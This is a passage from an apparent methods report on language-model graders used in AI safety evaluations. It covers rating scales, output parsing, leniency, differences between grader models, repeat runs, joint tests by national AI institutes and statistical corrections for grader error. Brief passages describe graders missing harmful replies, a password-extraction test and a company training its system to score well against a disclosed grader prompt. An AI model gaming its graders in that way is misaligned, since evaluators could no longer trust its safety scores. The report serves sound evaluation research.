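The difference between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales is small for a sample of 150 items. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 around the top figure, though comparing the scales on the same items is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests. The best scale also depended on the material. The 0 to 5 scale did best on four of the six tests, 0 to 100 on sentence similarity and 0 to 10 on chatbot answers, but each comparison used only 25 items.

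The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because 0 to 100 is the only scale they share and it did well in both. They also differ in several ways that affect the ranking:

- Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A 0-to-5 scale with one decimal place has 51 possible scores, so it is not the coarse five-point scale that many rubrics use.
- Vaugrante and Hagendorff's people rated only from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the graders with their average. A grader limited to whole numbers can't match an average of 2.5, which gives finer scales a built-in advantage on individual items.
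- In Li and colleagues' experiment, people used all three scales, so a scale could do badly because it made the human ratings less consistent. The male annotators' agreement with each other fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the female annotators' barely changed.
- Li and colleagues used older models without extended reasoning, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff used newer reasoning models.

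Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores on one scale with its scores on the others. After conversion to a common range, agreement averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for chatbot answers. The models ran at temperature 1, which adds randomness, so some of this disagreement would probably have occurred even if a model had used the same scale twice. Even so, a standards body shouldn't assume that it can convert a limit of 2 out of 5 into 40 out of 100.

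Fewer levels can also make graders look more consistent than they are, because an exact match is easier with fewer options. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, chose a five-point rubric after three graders tried rubrics with five to ten points. All three gave the same score on 40% of samples with five points and on 13% with ten. But when the researchers grouped the scores into broader bands, agreement was 70% with five points and 63% with ten, a difference of two samples out of 30.

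These experiments give a standards body better reasons to rule out some scales than to choose one. A scale that puts zero halfway between harmless and very harmful is a poor choice for measuring harm. Describing each score clearly probably matters more than choosing between a 5-point and a 100-point scale. If a standard only counts failures, a yes/no verdict may be enough. Gondara and colleagues advise against yes/no verdicts because these leave many responses tied, but ties are mainly a problem for someone who needs to pick the best response.

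### Output formats and the software that reads them

Some output formats make it harder for software to extract the verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested four formats and found that most models could include a JSON object in their output, but only a few consistently returned the object alone. Even with the same grader and prompt, a program that searches the output for the object would therefore read many verdicts that a program that accepts only JSON would reject.

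In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two graders gave their verdicts as ordinary text. Software could not read about 24% of one grader's verdicts, but it read almost all of the other's. The researchers traced the failures to a fault in how the text was generated and switched to an enforced output structure. They also stopped any rerun in which more than 1% of verdicts were unreadable. A standard could set a similar limit without requiring JSON.

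The format can also affect how well a grader judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests graders of AI agents' tool use, found that a JSON prompt with a field for each criterion beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a different grader and agent, the JSON prompt was 3.9 points better on easy items and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard items. Part of the benefit may come from making the grader address each criterion rather than from JSON itself.

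Asking for an explanation before the verdict seems to help some graders more than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation and measured how consistent the verdicts were. Consistency generally fell on easy items. On hard items, it often fell sharply for weaker models but stayed the same or rose slightly for a few of the strongest. Models that reason before they answer may need a written explanation less. In two other experiments, even the amount of reasoning made little difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing it changed neither accuracy nor leniency, and in *AgentJudgeBench* switching it off changed one grader's results by at most 0.2 points. An auditor might still want the explanation to see why a response passed.

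Some evaluators save money by reading the probabilities a grader gives to its first word, or token, and taking the likelier verdict, instead of letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this method on five graders that choose the better of two responses. Three of the graders failed to start with a verdict in 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers used the first-token probabilities on those pairs anyway, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner 89.7% of the time, because the method nearly always picked whichever response came first. When they let the graders finish writing, swapping the order changed the winner 47.5% of the time, about what coin tosses would give.

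Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a laboratory that checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. But an auditor who used the shortcut to test for bias towards the first response would greatly overestimate that bias. This matters for tests that compare a new model with an older one, such as a test of whether the new model is at least as safe. Gondara and colleagues found that graders can favour a position even when they write out a verdict. When three graders compared a response with itself, two called it a tie at least 95% of the time, but the third did so 42% of the time and usually favoured the first copy. Evaluators can reduce the problem by running each comparison in both orders.

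### Five ways to build a grader

A standard could also prescribe a grading procedure. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five for RAND:

- **Single rubric:** the grader gets one prompt with the task, the scale and a description of each score.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
- **List of items:** the grader checks each required element separately, and software adds up the results.
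- **Criteria decomposition:** a language model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt that gives the lowest error on artificial examples.

They tested these methods on five models and four sets of expert-graded material, but used only four of the methods on each set. They measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 means 10% of the scale.

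| Test | What the grader scored | Models for which the single rubric had the lowest error | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | 5 of 5 | None |
| TwistDNA | AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 4 of 5 | Metaprompting won once |
| PERSUADE | School essays | 3 of 5 | Metaprompting won once and tied once |
| BioTAQ | Written answers about biology | 2 of 5 | List of items won three times |

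The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of 20 cases, and most of its losses were well within the margin of error. The largest loss was on BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required elements. Checking the elements one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the single rubric. Smaller models may have trouble applying many criteria at once.

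The more elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. On HarmBench, metaprompting gave four models almost identical errors of about 0.44, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 under the single rubric. The rewritten rubric could have pushed all four towards the same scores regardless of the response. Prompt optimisation gave an error of 0.116 with GPT-4.1 mini but 0.469 with the larger GPT-4.1, so a committee that tested the method only on the smaller model would have missed the failure.

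Dev and colleagues sensibly recommend the single rubric as a default rather than a universal rule. They tested mostly OpenAI models and no reasoning models, so newer graders might perform better with the complicated methods. The results support a standard that lets a laboratory use another procedure if it can show lower error on the material it grades.

### Equal accuracy, different leniency

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment, graders gave yes/no verdicts on whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Each grader saw the question, the correct answer and Gemini's answer. Combining the ten grader models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 graders, which were 96.5% accurate on average.

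That figure is partly circular because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the graders agreed. This settled 553 of the 600 labels, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. A mistake shared by nearly all the graders would therefore count as correct. Even if the graders had been right only half the time on the 47 ambiguous answers, this method would have given an average accuracy of at least 94%. Their accuracy on those answers was 64.4%. The consensus labels are probably mostly right, since the graders were given the correct answer, but the experiment is better evidence of how graders differ than of how often they are right.

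The differences were largely in leniency, the share of a grader's errors in which it passes a bad answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the detailed one. The published error counts show how this would affect the tested model's score.

| Prompt | Wrong answers passed, of 12,000 verdicts | Right answers failed | Effect on the tested model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
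| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 2.1 points too high |
| Short, with examples | 283 | 103 | 1.5 points too high |
| Detailed | 249 | 226 | 0.2 points too high |

The detailed prompt caused more errors in total, but the errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall score was closer to the reference. This prompt would therefore suit a standard that limits the overall score better than one that depends on each verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because they are cheap and nearly as accurate. That advice is poorly suited to conformity assessment, because on this test a minimal prompt would favour the provider.

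The graders may have become stricter because of the detailed prompt's content rather than its length. The prompt also includes an instruction to fail an answer that reaches the right result through seriously flawed reasoning. A grader that follows this instruction applies a different rule, and some of its "errors" may be correct under that rule.

### The same prompt with different models

The choice of model affected verdicts more than prompt detail or reasoning effort did. On average, switching models changed 4.1% of all verdicts and 36.5% of those on the ambiguous answers, or about 17 of the 47. Changing the prompt detail changed 17.5% of the verdicts on ambiguous answers. Some of these changes are probably noise, because changing only the reasoning effort changed 13.5% of them without affecting accuracy.

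The next table shows five of the ten models, all with the same detailed prompt. Each gave 1,200 verdicts.

| Grader model | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Effect on the tested model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.7% | 61 | 2 | 4.9 points too high |
| Kimi K3 | 97.6% | 21 | 8 | 1.1 points too high |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 18 | 18 | None |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.6% | 4 | 25 | 1.8 points too low |
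| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 22 | 56 | 2.8 points too low |

The tested model's score could therefore vary by 7.7 points between laboratories that all used the prescribed prompt. A minimum accuracy of 97% would exclude the two graders at the extremes, but Kimi K3 and gpt-oss 120b, which have identical accuracy, would both qualify, and the scores they give would still differ by about 2.8 points. Separate limits on the two kinds of error would narrow that gap.

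Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because it was grading answers from another Google model, and graders sometimes favour text from their own model family. The experiment can't confirm this, since all the answers came from that one model, but a standard could reasonably bar providers from using their own models as the only grader.

The top-ranked model in the rating tasks varied with the combination of scale and prompt detail. Five different models ranked first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the 12 toxicity combinations and ninth in two. A committee that chose a model after testing with one scale and prompt could easily have chosen a different model if it had used another combination.

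### Averaging several graders

Each model in the rating tasks tended to rate either too high or too low, so combining models can cancel some of the bias. Suppose three graders are off by +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 points. Their average is off by 0.05, while a single grader is typically off by about 0.12. If all three err in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the typical bias.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested several kinds of three-grader groups, trying every possible group of each kind. Groups with three different models, whose scales and prompts could also differ, had 37% less bias than a single grader for sentiment and 35% less for toxicity. When all three models used the same scale and prompt, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using one model with three scales also reduced bias for toxicity, but nearly all of that reduction disappeared when the researchers excluded the −3 to 3 scale.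 Using more than three graders brought little further improvement.

For yes/no verdicts, a laboratory could take a majority vote, but the benefit is limited because graders tend to make mistakes on the same difficult answers. The 47 ambiguous answers account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. If these were all equally hard and three graders erred independently, a vote would raise accuracy on the 47 answers from 64% to about 71%. The gain would be smaller if the graders made the same mistakes.

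Using a group of graders also makes it easier to replace one of them. If a laboratory averages the scores from three graders and swaps Gemini 3.7 Flash for GPT-5.6 Terra, the tested model's score moves by about 2.6 points, compared with 7.7 for a single grader. However, grading every response three times costs more.

### Fixing the model as well

A fixed-method requirement would have to name a model and version to remove the differences between grader models. That would tie the standard to a commercial product, which its maker could change or withdraw before the committee had revised the text. The maker would also be supplying a compulsory instrument for assessing companies that might be its competitors.

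An open-weight model avoids some of these problems because laboratories can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. One of the two most accurate graders with the detailed prompt, gpt-oss 120b, is such a model. But a grader that never changes can become outdated. When Dev and colleagues began their work, they regarded Prometheus, an open-weight family built for grading, as the best of its kind for scoring single responses. On HarmBench, its error was 0.346, while the general-purpose models with the same kind of rubric had errors between 0.098 and 0.146. Its input was also limited to 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, so the researchers had to use a different baseline for the long records of AI agents at work.

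If a standard had required laboratories to grade with Prometheus, their results would have been consistent with each other, but their grader would have had more than twice the error of newer ones. A standard could instead use a frozen model as a common reference and let laboratories grade with a newer one, provided they report how the two models' grades differ on the same responses. It would then need a rule for deciding which grader is right when they disagree, and that rule would have to be based on human labels.

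## Repeat runs, comparisons between evaluators and checks against people

A grader's result can be wrong because the grader is inconsistent, because of how the laboratory set it up, or because it makes the same mistake every time. Repeating a test reveals inconsistency, and comparing results between laboratories shows how much the set-up matters. To find a mistake that every laboratory's grader makes, evaluators need people to label some of the responses.

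### How often a grader contradicts itself

Some graders almost always repeat their verdict on identical input, while others often change it. Most of the graders in *JudgeSense* agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts in Weng and colleagues' safety tests.

If 6.8% of verdicts change between two runs, about 27 would change in a test with 400 responses. Both runs use the same configuration, so a change from harmless to harmful is as likely as the reverse, and most of the changes cancel out. The overall harmful-response rate would usually move by less than 2.6 points, and averaging several runs would reduce this further. Averaging can't remove the effect of a strict prompt, which pushes every run in the same direction. Noise is a bigger problem if a standard forbids even one harmful response in some category, because a single changed verdict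 can then decide the result.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the noise. At this setting, a model should always choose the most likely next word. But computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The difference rarely matters unless two words are almost equally likely. But if the grader writes an explanation before its verdict, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

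A laboratory that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can get identical results on the same hardware by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. This makes an audit easier but doesn't make the verdicts more certain. A grader that gives two verdicts nearly equal probability will still return the same one every time, so repeat runs won't show how close the two were. A few extra runs at a higher temperature would help to find these cases.

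A provider may also update a hosted model between tests without changing its name. A laboratory can check for this by regrading a fixed set of responses at regular intervals and comparing how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose that after an update, 20 of 500 verdicts change from harmless to harmful and five change the other way, raising the harmful-response rate on this set by three percentage points. If the changes were only noise, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the grader has almost certainly become stricter.

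If the fixed set has human labels, the laboratory can also check whether the new version is more accurate. When a provider announces a withdrawal, the laboratory should run both the old and new graders on the fixed set while both are available. It should also add recent responses to the set periodically, because a grader may score old responses as before but score new kinds of response differently.

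### Joint tests by national AI institutes

The closest thing to a comparison between laboratories is a series of joint exercises by members of the Network, the group of government AI institutes that issued the July 2026 guidance. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began with a pilot in which it tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results.

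The second exercise covered ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how Singapore's institute put requests about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the responses, and institutes from several countries then labelled the responses in their own languages. The grader and the people disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six languages:

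| Language | Disagreement between grader and people |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These figures seem to include disagreement about whether a response counts as a refusal, which matters less for safety. The French team reports 97% agreement with the grader on whether responses were acceptable, so a disagreement rate of 8.3% seems too high to reflect that question alone.

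Japan's institute published full counts for 400 responses from each of the two models, whose names it withheld:

| System under test | Unacceptable according to people | Of these, caught by the grader | Rate according to people | Rate according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The grader agreed with people on acceptability for 90% of Model 1's responses and 95% of Model 2's, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. It never rejected a response that people found acceptable. With a limit of 15% unacceptable responses, Model 1 would pass according to the grader but fail according to people. The real gap between the grader's and people's judgments may be larger, since the annotators could see the grader's verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

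The grader's most common mistake was to accept responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful content. It also made some obvious errors. In a French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012". The grader marked the secret as kept.

It is hard to tell how much of the variation between languages comes from the grader. The Japanese results, for instance, reflect both the grader's ability in Japanese and the strictness of the Japanese annotators. The direction of the errors also varied. Kenya's institute found that the grader labelled more Kiswahili responses as refusals than people did, while in Japanese it missed 159 of the 376 refusals that people identified. Without human labels, these problems might have gone unnoticed. The International Network of AI Safety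 Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, an early account of the exercise, reports that the automated results looked relatively comparable across languages, but that human experts had found errors in them.

### Greater disagreement about AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks for each agent in each language. This time the organisers used two graders and kept the graders' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Depending on the language, the larger grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human annotators.

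Some of the disagreement was about what should count as a failure. If an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people failed it for partial compliance, but some graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. A clearer rubric could fix this, but it would help less when a grader identified that an agent had started a harmful task and still classified the result as an "outright refusal".

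The organisers had to rewrite the grader prompt during the exercise. The first version listed only ways to fail, and graders using it sometimes flagged successful outcomes as failures. The final version also asked the grader to work out whether each task was malicious, although the evaluators already knew. France's institute wrote an alternative that left this question out, but tried it with a different model, so its results aren't directly comparable with the main ones. Korea's institute ran one agent five times at each of 11 temperature settings and found no significant difference in its pass rate with either grader. The result is mildly reassuring about repeatability, although Korea varied the agent's temperature, not the grader's.

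### Agreement depends on the question

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for Canada's AI Safety Institute, compared six graders on the same responses. GPT-4o-mini produced the responses to 300 requests about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime and similar topics. The researchers also had the responses translated into five other languages. Each grader answered six yes/no questions, including whether the response was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings. The table shows the range of agreement across the six languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

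| Question | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Does it contain warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

On the safety of regulated advice, the graders gave the same verdict 74% to 79% of the time, yet their agreement was no better than chance. Most graders rated nearly everything safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe because it judged such advice inappropriate for a language model to give. This looks more like a difference of policy than random error. The prompt did not define "safe", so each grader had to supply its own definition. A standard that specified whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score, and with what warnings, would probably remove much of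 the disagreement.

Agreement on violence may be better partly because the responses were easier to grade, as GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these requests or gave standard disclaimers. The published figures for regulated advice are identical in French and Farsi for all six questions, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

The graders also changed their own verdicts when the researchers translated or rephrased a response. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe even though it lacked them too. Some rephrasings made a recommendation stronger or more cautious, so a different safety verdict could have been justified. The researchers used the models' default temperatures, so their figures include ordinary variation between runs, and they report no exact repeats that would measure it.

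### What an interlaboratory study would look like

In an interlaboratory study, many laboratories measure the same material under the same instructions. None of the Network's exercises did this for graders. Singapore ran the main tests in the second and third exercises, and the annotators in each country mostly worked on different languages. In the third exercise's cybersecurity tests, the UK, the EU and Australia started from a common set-up, but each changed different settings. The experiments by Zhang, by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, and by others each came from a single research group, so they weren't interlaboratory studies either.

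ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, shows how to analyse such a study. It treats each result as the sum of an overall average, an effect specific to the laboratory and an error that changes with every run. If every laboratory repeats the test the same number of times, the calculation is:

between-laboratory variance = variance of the laboratories' averages − (within-laboratory variance / number of runs)

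reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

Suppose ten laboratories each grade the same 1,000 stored responses three times. The harmful-response rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 points within a laboratory, and the laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. The between-laboratory variance is 2² − 0.5²/3, or about 3.9. Adding the within-laboratory variance of 0.5² gives a reproducibility variance of about 4.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. ISO 5725 multiplies each standard deviation by 2.8 to find the largest difference to expect between two results 95% of the time. That limit is 1.4 points for two runs in one laboratory and about 5.7 points for runs in two different laboratories.

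The organisers could run the study in two rounds. Every laboratory would use the same grader model, prompt and software in the first round, then build its own grader from a shared rubric in the second. If the laboratories disagreed much less in the first round, fixing the configuration would make results considerably more comparable. Some responses should also have expert labels that the laboratories can't see, because ten laboratories using the same flawed prompt could agree almost perfectly on the wrong rate. The study should cover several systems, since Zhang's prompts changed GPT-4.1's rate by two points and DeepSeek V3's by 24.

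A study that uses stored responses leaves out variation in the system under test, which can be large. In the cybersecurity tests, Seah and colleagues had two agents attempt 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the second agent did the same with 39. NIST's AI 800-3, introduced in NIST's *New Report* in February 2026, offers a way to measure this kind of variation, using a statistical model to separate differences between test questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of language models scored roughly 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logic, but answered individual table questions more consistently.

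NIST applied the method to 22 models under test, not to graders, but an evaluator could add terms for the grader and the laboratory. The results would show whether to spend money on more test items, repeat runs or better graders. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A standard would have to specify which one its limit applies to, because the second has a wider margin of error.

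### Separating bias from noise

Agreement statistics don't show whether a grader is erratic or consistently too strict. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a method that can tell the difference, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain with simulated data. For a yes/no verdict, the basic equation would be:

log-odds of a "harmful" verdict = baseline + grader effect + system effect + effect of this grader on this system

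The grader effect shows how strict a grader is overall. The last term shows whether it treats one system differently from others, for example by favouring models from its own family. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, people and automated graders had a Krippendorff's alpha below zero, meaning they agreed less than would be expected by chance. The people consistently gave higher scores, and agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed that difference. Evaluators can correct a consistent difference more easily than erratic verdicts.

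The method also lets evaluators test whether a grader is close enough to people for practical purposes. They set a range of differences that are too small to matter, then check whether the whole margin of error falls inside it. This is better than finding no significant difference, which can happen because the sample is small. However, under the range that Dubois and colleagues mention as common, 0.18 on the log-odds scale, harmful-response rates of 5% and 5.9% would count as close enough, as would rates of 50% and 54.5%. A standards body should probably set its own range in percentage points.

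The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains the method in plain language and links to free software for running it. Laboratories would still have to choose which people to compare the grader with. RAND found that its best single-rubric grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and sometimes better. For specialised material, non-expert labels might therefore be no better than the grader they are supposed to check.

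### Correcting a rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can estimate the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

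Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose two laboratories grade the same 3,000 responses, of which 400 are harmful. The first has a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 340 harmful responses and 260 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 20%. The second laboratory's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It flags 380 harmful responses and 520 harmless ones, and reports 30%. The correction brings both to the same figure:

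- First laboratory: (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%
- Second laboratory: (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%

Without correcting their results, one laboratory would pass the system and the other would fail it at a limit of 25%, and both would wrongly fail it at a limit of 15%. If the laboratories know their graders' error rates, they can correct for them and reach the same decision with different graders.

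### How many human labels it takes

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, the correction that the Network's guidance mentions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version called PPI++:

corrected rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the unlabelled responses − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

Evaluators choose the weight λ that gives the smallest margin of error, and this value depends on how useful the grader is. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version of the formula, while setting it to 0 ignores the grader and uses only the human labels.

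The following table compares the methods for the first laboratory's grader, using standard variance formulas. It assumes that people label a random sample of the system's responses and that the grader also scores a very large number of unlabelled responses.

| Method | Margin of error with 200 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 points | about 1,110 |
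| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.7 points | about 1,620 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 4.4 points | about 980 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 3.6 points | about 660 |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. Its advantage is that laboratories may be able to reuse its labels for several systems. A shared set of 1,620 labels could serve ten systems, while prediction-powered inference would need about 660 new labels for each, or 6,600 in total.

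Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) support this kind of reuse in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the labelled responses come from a different mix of material, if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Prediction-powered inference can give a biased estimate in that situation.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That number shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the corrected estimate in the example is 0% and the interval can't extend any lower. The estimate is 0% because the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and also accepts 30% of all answers.

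The researchers also recommend starting with a small pilot, for example ten labels each for harmful and harmless responses, to decide which labels to collect next. When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless responses, because even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects nearly every response, while an error in the estimated miss rate affects only a few. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many harms the grader misses should still label extra harmful responses.

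### When error rates differ between systems

The Rogan-Gladen correction can be badly wrong if a laboratory measures a grader's errors on one system and applies them to another. Suppose the second laboratory's grader has a specificity of 0.80 on the responses used to check it, but 0.85 on a new system's responses. If the new system's true rate is 13.3%, the grader reports 25.7%, and the correction turns this into 7.6%, little more than half the true rate.

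The Japanese figures from Vij and colleagues suggest that this can happen in practice. The grader caught 51% of Model 1's unacceptable responses and 37% of Model 2's, with no false alarms for either model. It put Model 2's rate of unacceptable responses at 2.8%. Correcting that rate with the grader's sensitivity on Model 1 gives 5.4%, but people put it at 7.5%. Model 2 had only 30 unacceptable responses, so the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

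Fiedler found clearer differences with questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Fiedler measured grader quality with Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. The table shows how well two graders judged the answers of two models.

| Subject | Grader | Youden's J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | Youden's J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
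|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The correction divides by J, so a weak grader magnifies any mismatch between the models' error rates. In a simulation where two models truly differed by five points, the shared correction eventually did worse than the uncorrected verdicts. PPI++ performed much better because it uses labels from each model.

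Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. This requires labeled outputs from every model, which partly offsets the reduction in labeling that makes the Rogan-Gladen correction attractive.

Error rates don't always differ between systems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether recommended products were in a company's catalogue. The grader's net bias was −0.041 on recommendations from a model by the grader's developer and −0.039 on those from three other models. Judging harm leaves more room for bias than matching a title to a catalogue, so a standards body shouldn't assume that safety graders' bias is as similar across systems.

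### Small samples and rare harms

The correction also becomes unstable when an error rate is estimated from only a few labels. One catalogue in that study had only three labelled examples of products that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

Even a reasonable number of labels may not be enough when harm is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The model correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity 0.968) and 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871). The corrected rate falls below zero whenever the measured rate is less than 3.2%, and the researchers set it to zero in those cases.

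If a safety grader had the same record and reported a harmful-response rate of 8%, the corrected rate would be 5.7%. But 91 out of 94 is consistent with a specificity from about 0.91 to 0.99. At the lower end the corrected rate is zero, and at the upper end it is about 8%. A laboratory that reported only the 5.7% could therefore pass a system under a 6% limit without good evidence. The peer-review study properly accounted for this uncertainty by varying the error rates in 10,000 simulations and including the results in its margins of error.

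### When people disagree about the label

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a set procedure resolves their disagreements. If one annotator calls 6% of a system's responses harmful and another calls 10% harmful, the methods will give about 6% or 10% depending on whose labels the evaluator uses. Collecting more labels narrows the margin of error around each figure but doesn't bring the two closer together.

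The Network's exercises produced several disagreements of this kind. In one case, two responses about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on and the English annotator did not. Seah and colleagues report that annotators also reached different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions. Some tended to choose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. The organisers left those cases out when calculating how often graders and people disagreed.

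Some disagreements have a legal cause. Canada's institute labelled Cantonese responses according to the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request, for text from T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether the models would violate copyright. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was not a valid test there. A standard that relies on human labels would have to specify which country's law applies. It would also have to require several people to label the same responses, so that the evaluator can report how often they disagree.

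## What evaluators disclose and whether disclosure invites gaming

Outsiders can check or correct a harmful-response rate only if the evaluator discloses enough about how the grader produced it. Most published results include far too little detail for this. The main argument for keeping grader prompts private is that a company with access to the prompt can train its system specifically to score well with the grader. The benefit of secrecy depends on who runs the grader.

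### What recent reports contain

Some researchers describe their graders in almost enough detail for someone else to rebuild them. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write business software, names the grader model, sets its temperature to 0 and prints the prompt template with an example rubric. It also reports that the software that reads the verdicts caps scores at the maximum and leaves an item out of the calculation if it can't read the verdict. The second rule is worth disclosing because the treatment of unreadable verdicts can decide whether a system passes.

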